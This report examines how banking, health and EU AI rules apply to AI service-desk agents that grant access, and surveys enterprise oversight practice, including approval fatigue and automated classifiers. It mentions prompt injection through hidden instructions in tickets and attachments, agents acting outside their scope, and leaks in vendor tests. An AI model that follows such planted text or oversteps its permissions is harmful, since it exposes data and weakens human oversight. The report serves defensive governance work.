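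HIPAA's Security Rule covers hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The US health department has been working on a stricter version but has moved the planned date for the final text from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). The existing rule remains fully enforceable until then, as another law firm, Clark Hill, stresses in *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*.

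The existing rule gives hospitals more discretion than the two financial regimes give banks, because it labels some safeguards "required" and others "addressable". A hospital must adopt an addressable safeguard if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it decides otherwise, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

### A request for access to the payments system

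Suppose a clerk at a bank moves to the payments team and asks the service desk agent for the right to release payments. The bank operates in New York and the EU, so it has to follow both sets of financial rules. At a hospital, a nurse moves to the cardiology ward and asks for access to that ward's patient records. The agent has its own account in both cases because neither employee could grant the access themselves.

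The agent must first verify who is making a request. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Multi-Factor Authentication* requires the bank to use MFA for "any individual" who accesses any of its information systems. The bank's chief information security officer may approve an equivalent or stronger control in writing and must review that decision at least once a year. The EU standard requires strong authentication for remote access, privileged access and access to systems that support critical functions, which surely include payments. HIPAA requires the hospital to verify the identity of anyone seeking access to patient data but does not mention MFA.

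Mandatory MFA is one of the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule still waiting for a final decision. Compliance Hub's *HIPAA Security Rule 2026* argues that the US regulator has in effect expected MFA for years, which may describe how the rule is enforced but goes further than its text.

These rules require a login check but do not set out how a service desk should identify someone who has lost the means to pass it, which is the gap the Clorox attacker allegedly used. Firms can therefore choose whether to call the employee back on a number from the personnel file. A bank whose agent replaces the second factor for anyone who asks would find it hard to argue that it uses MFA properly, but that conclusion rests more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

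The agent must then establish whether the clerk needs the access. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Access privileges and management* (2017), as amended in 2023, limits access to nonpublic information to what is "necessary to perform the user's job". The EU standard also requires least privilege, and it requires firms to prevent combinations of rights that could let someone circumvent controls. If the clerk keeps the right to enter payments from her old job and can now release them, she could pay herself without anyone else's involvement. An agent that only checks whether payments staff may release payments would miss this, so it must also check her existing rights and remove the old one.

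HIPAA's Security Rule calls for hospitals to have policies on who may access which records, and its Privacy Rule generally limits staff to the minimum their role requires. The hospital decides what that minimum is for each role, such as a cardiology nurse. It must also have a procedure for obtaining patient data in an emergency. An agent that waits for a supervisor's approval therefore cannot be the only way to open a record, because a patient may need treatment before the supervisor answers.

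An agent's access rights need the same scrutiny as a clerk's. Part 500 counts a service account as privileged if it can add or change other accounts, as most agents that grant access can. It requires banks to limit the number of privileged accounts, what they can do and when they are used. The EU standard requires firms to assign privileged access only when it is needed. An agent that holds administrator rights all day but uses them for only a few minutes fits poorly with both rules. Temporary rights of the kind Microsoft offers in preview would fit better.

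Someone must be able to reconstruct an access grant after it is made. The EU standard requires firms to log access control, identity management and changes, and to protect the logs from tampering. Firms must limit shared accounts as far as possible and ensure that users can be identified for their actions "at all times". A service account shared by several agents would be difficult to defend under this rule, particularly for payments. HIPAA requires a unique name or number for each user, and systems that record and examine activity involving patient data.

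New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Audit Trail* (2017) requires companies to maintain audit trails that help them detect and respond to harmful security events, and to keep the records for at least five years. Each company bases its trails on its own risk assessment, so not every entry an agent creates falls under the rule. A bank that needs its agent's entries for its audit trail has to copy them elsewhere, because ServiceNow and Okta normally keep entries for a much shorter time.

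None of these rules expressly requires a firm to keep the text that the agent read before it acted, though that text could be the most important evidence after an attack. A log might show that the agent gave the clerk access at 10:14 and that its account was authorised to do so, while the instruction that led it to grant access was in an attachment that someone later deleted. A bank should keep the ticket, its attachments and the approval record together for as long as it keeps the log.

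The time limits differ a great deal:

| | New York Part 500 | DORA and its standards | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of access rights | At least once a year | At least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical functions | No fixed interval |
| Keeping records | Five years for audit trails | The firm sets the period for its logs | Six years for required documentation, with no separate period for system logs |
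| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened | Within four hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | To affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of their data |

Six months is a long time between reviews if employees can create an agent in an afternoon. But both financial regimes also require firms to withdraw access that is no longer necessary, so the bank could not leave an abandoned agent active until the next review.

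### Whether a person has to approve

None of these three regimes expressly requires a human to approve individual access requests, though the EU rules come closest. A bank or hospital may still have to involve a person to meet other duties.

Part 500 requires the security chief's written approval for some exceptions to its controls, such as a substitute for MFA, but its section on access does not describe an approval step. HIPAA's relevant safeguards cover procedures for authorising or supervising staff who work with patient data, and policies for granting access. These safeguards are addressable, so the hospital decides how to carry them out.

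The EU standard requires firms to keep the functions that approve a change to IT systems independent of those that request and implement it. This separation of duties covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". It is debatable whether adding the clerk to a group counts as such a change. The standard deals with access rights in a different article, which suggests that a routine grant does not. Changing what everyone in the payments group may do would more likely count, as would giving the agent a new tool.

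The access article has its own requirement for separation of duties, and obliges firms to assign responsibility for granting, reviewing and revoking access rights. It does not explicitly require the responsible party to look at every request. DORA requires managers to approve the process for making changes, which is also different from approving each change.

A bank could therefore argue that software may approve the clerk's request. The argument is strong when the software follows fixed rules in ordinary code. Many companies already give new employees a standard set of access rights when the personnel department records their job, and the EU standard encourages this kind of automation where it is feasible and appropriate. A manager has decided in advance what access each job needs, and the program applies that decision the same way every time.

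When a language model decides whether an access request is reasonable, nobody has approved its individual judgments in advance. If one agent both approves and grants the access, the two functions are formally separate but not independent in practice. Using a second agent as the approver helps less than expected, because both agents might read the same ticket and follow the same instruction hidden in it. The bank would also have trouble naming the person accountable for the decision.

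For the payments system, it is safest for the team's manager to approve the request through a channel the agent cannot write to. For low-risk access, the bank could use code to check the request against a list of rights that managers have already approved for each job. The agent would then collect the details and explain the result, but would not decide whether to grant access.

### Testing, changes and suppliers

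The EU standard requires firms to test IT systems before they use them, with more testing for more critical ones. The rule also covers systems that employees outside the IT department develop or manage, subject to a risk-based approach. It therefore covers an agent that the payments team builds for itself, even if the team regards it as an office shortcut.

Replaying old tickets is a good test for a service desk agent, but a bank in the EU must normally anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise the data before copying it to a test system. The responsible function can approve exceptions for specific occasions and limited periods. Removing names could make the test less realistic, since an agent may need them to tell two employees apart. Giving each employee a consistent pseudonym would keep most of the test's value.

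Changes are harder to control when the vendor supplies the model. A new model may respond to the same instructions with different steps, even though the bank has changed nothing. The standard defines a change broadly enough to include a software update, but the bank can only test an update it knows about. The bank would be sensible to ask for notice of model updates in the contract and to repeat the replay test before a new model handles payments.

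Some risk will remain after testing. The EU standard requires firms to keep an inventory of the risks they accept, with reasons, and to review it at least once a year. Prompt injection belongs in this inventory because it may never have a complete fix. The firm would then have to explain why the agent needs to read outsiders' tickets and change access rights, and check at each review whether better defences have become available.

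Firms keep these duties when they buy the agent from a vendor. Under DORA, financial firms remain fully responsible for their IT suppliers' compliance. The technical standard also requires them to consider implementing the settings a vendor recommends. If ServiceNow recommends supervised execution for sensitive actions, a bank that lets its agent change payment rights without supervision should have a documented reason. This rule helps less where the risky setting is the vendor's default, as it was with ServiceNow's automatic agent teams.

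New York's rules have a separate section on suppliers, and its regulator has been paying more attention to them. Pape (2026) reports in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* that many banks cannot say what software their IT provider runs. In September the state also wanted firms to identify cases where one provider supports several critical functions, as Pape (2026) reports in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*. A ticketing platform that holds the requests, the approvals and the agent is a plausible example.

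HIPAA requires a hospital to have a special contract with any supplier that handles patient data on its behalf. This may include an agent's vendor, even if the hospital bought the product only for IT support. For example, a nurse who reports a fault in the records system may attach a screenshot showing a patient's name and diagnosis. Once the vendor's product stores or processes that ticket for the hospital, the vendor is handling patient data.

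### Reporting a wrong grant

If an agent gives an impostor access to a bank's payments system, New York requires the bank to report the incident within 72 hours of determining that it is reportable. Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* advises companies to record when they make that determination. If the attack leads to an extortion payment, the bank must report the payment within 24 hours and explain within 30 days why it was necessary.

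DORA requires firms to report only major incidents, which they identify using criteria such as the number of clients affected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting sets out an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. Firms must also inform their board of major incidents (DORA, reprinted in Hannes Snellman, *ICT-related incident management, classification and reporting*) and tell clients about any that affect their financial interests (DORA, reprinted in Springlex, 2022).

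The regimes treat honest mistakes differently. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises security and does harm, which could include an agent granting the wrong access without being deceived. HIPAA also covers accidental disclosures of patient data, with some exceptions, such as when the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Part 500 defines a security event as an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to disrupt or misuse it. That definition fits an impostor well, but it less clearly fits an agent that misread an honest clerk's request and gave her too much access.

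### Official guidance that names agents

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to publish texts specifically about agents. Most contain recommendations or questions and create no duties, but a supervisor may still expect a firm to have read them.

Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator issued a request for information on agents shortly before December 7. One of the request's four subjects is agents' actions and controls, and another is the security risks that agents pose. The request concerns consumer-facing agents, so an internal service desk is not its main target. Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow said the answers would inform future policy.

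Part 500 already gives the regulator some leverage because it requires companies to keep their risk assessments up to date. According to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*, the regulator has said that the launch of powerful new models can make an update necessary. A bank could not reasonably leave its own new service desk agent out of such an update.

US federal banking agencies, by contrast, spent 2026 placing agents outside their guidance, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. State attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Ordinary security law still applies to a bank's agents. Supervisors are also paying attention in private. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who described growing efforts by banking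 regulators to contain AI risks.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discussed agents in its December 2025 oversight report. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or take many steps that are difficult to audit. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track what agents do. The report adds no obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply to its members whatever technology they use.

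The US standards agency NIST is working on how to tell agents apart and control their rights. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's publications, but regulators and customers often treat them as a benchmark.

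Companies outside government are also free to disregard the advice from the Australian and British cyber agencies.

In November 2025, Singapore's monetary authority, MAS, proposed guidelines for financial institutions on AI risk, including the risk from agents. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026 that any organisation can use. It recommends that companies limit an agent's powers in advance and require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. This advice is more explicit than anything in the three binding regimes, and it would cover the clerk's request if the bank considers payment rights significant.

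*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, finds that the risks of agents acting under delegated authority depend on their access and the controls around them, as well as on the model's abilities. The paper expressly does not state policy or create requirements, even for firms in Dubai.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. An agent that resets passwords, diagnoses laptops or grants access to folders is not normally high-risk, even at a bank. DORA therefore matters much more than the AI Act for the clerk's request.

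An employer can move an agent into the high-risk category by giving it other work. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate employees' performance or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that sends network faults to the network team is unlikely to qualify, but one that ranks technicians by their past behaviour and gives the best tickets to the highest ranked probably does. The list also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which could matter to a company that lets an agent control such equipment.

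Under the EU AI Act, checking a face or voice only to confirm an employee's identity does not make a system high-risk. However, the Act has banned inferring emotions from an employee's voice in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice agent for the service desk therefore should not score how angry or stressed a calling employee sounds, although vendors of customer service software have long sold such features.

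The high-risk duties on uses such as employment were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A company whose agent may be high-risk should check the amended text before it relies on the later date. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system starts on August 2, 2026. It applies to providers of ordinary chat agents too, unless it is obvious that the agent is an AI system, and an employer that builds its own agent may count as the provider.

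The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that competent people can monitor, override and stop them. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, even for these systems. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

### Are rules for human users enough?

The argument for keeping the existing rules is that they specify results without prescribing the technology. The EU standard already requires firms to identify and authenticate "natural persons and systems", and HIPAA limits access to people or software programs that have been granted it. The DFSA similarly finds in its paper that existing frameworks "remain relevant". Several failures at technology companies would also have broken these rules at a bank. For example, a regulator could object to the weak identity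 checks behind BodySnatcher without a law about agents.

Specific rules could also become outdated. A law written in 2024 might have focused on chatbots' answers and missed agents' access rights. Firms that already answer to several regulators would have to reconcile another set of definitions, and might spend their effort deciding whether a product counts as an agent.

Critics can argue that the wording of New York's rule fits agents poorly. The rule limits access to what a user's job requires and requires companies to end access promptly after "departures". An agent has no job description unless somebody writes one, and it doesn't leave a company the way an employee does. Lawyers can interpret these terms broadly enough to cover agents, but two banks may interpret them differently. The rule also requires MFA for individuals but doesn't specify how strongly an agent must authenticate itself.

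More seriously, a company could comply with the access rules and still suffer a leak like the one in Costello's ServiceNow test, where every step was permitted. Unique accounts and complete logs would not have prevented that leak. Rules for human users are based on the assumption that people decide for themselves how to use their access, but an agent may follow instructions in text written by a stranger.

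The existing rules adequately cover who may hold access, but are weaker on whose instructions an agent may follow and where it may send what it reads. Regulators could address much of this by interpreting current law. They could state that an agent that grants access holds a privileged account, that its approver must be independent of the model, and that firms must keep the text that led to each sensitive action. New York could easily do the first, because its definition of a privileged account already includes service accounts. A human approval requirement would need more care, because a manager who confirms a hundred requests a day may comply without reading any of them.

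## Which controls enterprises impose in practice

The law rarely requires a person to approve an agent's actions, so most companies set their own rules. Evidence about these rules comes mainly from surveys, most of them funded by vendors that sell monitoring or security software.

### How much autonomy companies accept

In October 2026 Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, published a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* that 77% said their organisation was hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. Riverbed made a stronger claim in its own headline, that 77% "Require Human Approval", as reprinted in The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026). Kobie (2026)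 writes in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* that these organisations "didn't want to" let AI make such decisions without approval.

A company that is hesitant about agents might still let one reset passwords every day without the approval that other companies require. The finding also covers IT operations in general, including networks and servers, so it is only a rough guide to how companies treat tickets and access rights.

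The hesitation has a practical basis, since 51% of respondents in the same survey said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*). Technical specialists, who run these systems, favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did.

ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026* comes closer to actual practice because it offered respondents statements to choose from. Thirty-six percent chose the most cautious of the three published answers, "We use AI, but humans make the final decisions". Another 22% said they allowed some autonomous decisions in specific scenarios, and 16% said their organisation fully trusted AI to make and execute operational decisions. If each respondent chose one answer, companies that accept some autonomy are about as common as those that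 leave every final decision to people.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, while 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. Token Security, which sells software for managing the accounts of agents and other programs, commissioned the survey. According to The Paypers, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

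A survey by Cisco (2026), which makes network equipment, seems to contradict Riverbed's. It reports that 80% of 1,396 respondents accept high or full autonomy for AI on production networks, and that 24% endorse it with no human oversight. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, gives the sample as 1,000. But Cisco's respondents also wanted approval gates, policy limits and a way to override the AI, so many of them could have told Riverbed that they were hesitant. Question wording can produce apparent contradictions even within one survey. TeamViewer, which sells remote support software, found that 61% of respondents preferred AI to take no independent action, yet 70% were comfortable with autonomous AI if they could step in when needed.

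The most common arrangement is probably to let agents do low-risk work on their own and require approval for the rest. How well this works depends largely on which tasks a company treats as low-risk. A password reset can be risky even though it is routine. A few bad resets allegedly let the attacker into Clorox's systems.

### What counts as an incident

In an October announcement, ServiceNow said its poll of cybersecurity leaders found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an "agentic security incident" in the past year. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports the figure without defining an incident or giving the sample size or the survey question. IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) reports 92% for Germany, also without a definition. The phrase could cover anything from an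 injection that a filter blocked to the theft of a customer database, so the figure doesn't show that 88% of firms suffered harm.

Other surveys in 2026 counted different things. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, included suspected incidents. Economist Enterprise (2026), with support from the security company Rubrik, asked about disruptive incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security vendor Cequence.

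| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | A security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" | 88% |
| ServiceNow, in Kelly | Cybersecurity leaders | An "agentic security incident" | 88% (UK) |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident | 65% |
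| EMA, in Infosecurity Magazine | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |

Disruptive incidents should be rarer than suspected ones, yet they have the highest share in the table. The surveys therefore probably differ more because of who answered and how they understood the question than because of how often agents fail.

EMA's survey is more useful because it separates misbehaviour from harm. Agents had acted outside their scope at 65% of the companies, but only 29% reported a measurable impact. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 61% of the companies with an incident said it had exposed data, which is about 40% of the whole sample. Harm seems common in both surveys, though well below 88%. Neither survey reports results for service desks separately.

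Ordinary errors are also common. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports on a survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries by Ivanti, which sells IT management software. In the survey, 68% had seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations, including 52% whose teams caught the errors in time and 16% who said some had slipped through.

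### The most common controls

The Cloud Security Alliance's figures suggest that the most common controls are reviews of agents' permissions (68%) and clear limits on what agents may do (66%), followed by documentation of each agent's purpose (59%) and human review of riskier actions (53%). Only 21% of organizations have a formal process for retiring agents, although AppOmni's BodySnatcher demonstration showed that an unused agent can be dangerous.

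In ServiceNow's survey, 47% reported having a complete set of evidence about agents, 32% an automated check before deployment, and 20% a named person responsible. These figures come from different respondents and don't fit exactly into the same ranking, but together they suggest that companies more often write rules and review permissions than make one person answerable for an agent or plan its removal.

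A few companies have disclosed details of their own controls that survey totals can't show, such as which tickets an agent may close alone or how staff reverse its mistakes. King and Mendis, for example, have a person approve every change their ServiceNow agent makes. The figures published by Docusign and Raleigh cover how many requests AI handles or should handle, but not the approval rules. ServiceNow's principle for its own agents is that even when an agent acts independently, "someone must govern its impact."

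Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives an example from programming. An engineer, Kai, built a tool that sent any sensitive action to a person in Slack for review. Kai later replaced it with Anthropic's automated check, but still personally reviews work that affects other teams. A service desk could use the same threshold by letting an agent restart a requester's laptop without approval but requiring approval to change a shared folder.

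Large buyers can also press for controls through their contracts with suppliers, if they know what to ask for. A ServiceNow-branded summary from GovExec reports that 77% of leaders at US government agencies consider defined oversight frameworks essential, but only 6% of agencies have one for third parties and vendors. An agency without one can still negotiate, but its demands may vary from one supplier to the next.

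### Rules that companies cannot enforce

Many companies haven't checked whether their limits on agents work. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders in EMA's survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Cequence sells products for this problem, but that alone can't easily explain a gap of 61 percentage points.

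About 40% of organizations also struggle to trace what their agents did, according to a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks cited in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents employees build in customer databases and project trackers often run on the employees' own credentials. The log may then name only the employee, which can make the agent's actions harder to trace.

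A company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. Only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders Rubrik surveyed claimed "full visibility", according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. In Germany, 59% of the security teams in ServiceNow's survey had a complete, current inventory of the agents in use, though 83% of companies had at least 100 agents.

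Even known agents can be hard to stop in time. Only 36% of the UK respondents to ServiceNow's survey said they could contain an incident within 24 hours. Besides switching off the agent, staff may also have to withdraw access it granted and replace passwords it exposed. Because an agent can grant access in seconds, a company that needs a day to respond depends heavily on preventing wrong actions, and many companies rely on human approval to do this.

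### How carefully people approve

The best evidence on how people handle approval requests comes from programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and people should approve them.

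In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests. The software blog Hyrax reports that they blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Service desk staff would have to refuse a several times larger share of dangerous requests for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. Anthropic's solution is a second program, a classifier, that judges each action. According to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. If people had reviewed the remaining 116 and caught them at the testers' average rate, they would have stopped about 16 more.

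The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells, and it involves code. A service desk classifier might do worse, because an access request can look ordinary and still come from an impostor. Anthropic left automatic approval optional for Enterprise customers, so large companies still have to decide whether to give up manual review.

IBM argues that when agents make thousands of decisions a day, "control can no longer hinge on human approval gates", and companies have to build limits into their systems in advance. A company with 500 agents that each ask for approval ten times a day would have to answer 5,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take almost 42 hours every day, and 30 seconds is not enough to find out whether a marketing employee needs the finance department's budget folder.

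Approving every step is only one way to supervise an agent, and a poor one. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, apparently because they had shifted their attention to the moments that needed it. Relying on interruption works less well on a service desk, because adding someone to a group is over before anyone can interrupt, while a coding session can last forty minutes.

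Hyrax also reports a result that is more relevant to service desks. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach rather than any danger in the plan, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it describes a whole piece of work.

### Designs that keep review meaningful

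The obvious first step is to ask for approval less often, because the testers' attention declined so quickly. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 63% of organisations named the risk of an action as a main signal for governing agents. A service desk could let its agent unlock accounts that employees locked by mistyping a password, and require approval for new login devices, administrator roles and access to finance or personnel files. The agent should also send one request for the whole ticket instead of one for each step. For the budget folder, the finance director would see who is asking, why, for how long and what else the group can open.

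A second approver adds limited protection. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch about 25%. Each may assume that the other has checked, which would lower that figure. The second person adds more when they know something the first doesn't, such as when the folder's owner reviews a request after a service desk member has confirmed the requester's identity.

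The notification emails that Clorox required could not reliably prevent a fraudulent login change, because an attacker can act before anyone reads them. If a new login device started working only some hours after the email, the real employee would have time to object and stop the change. Legitimate requests would be delayed too, so a company would need a faster route for employees who can prove their identity in person.

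A company can require fewer approvals when an agent's actions are easy to reverse. If an agent adds the wrong person to a mailing list, staff can remove them with little harm. If it gives the wrong person access to a budget folder, staff can revoke the access but can't recover files that person has already copied. Companies should therefore reserve approval for actions whose effects they can't undo, even when the change itself is easy to reverse.

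A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them a harmful request that the system would never carry out, even if they approved it. Many companies already test employees this way with fake phishing emails. If approvers approve most of the planted requests, the company should give them fewer requests to review or stop letting the agent perform that type of action.
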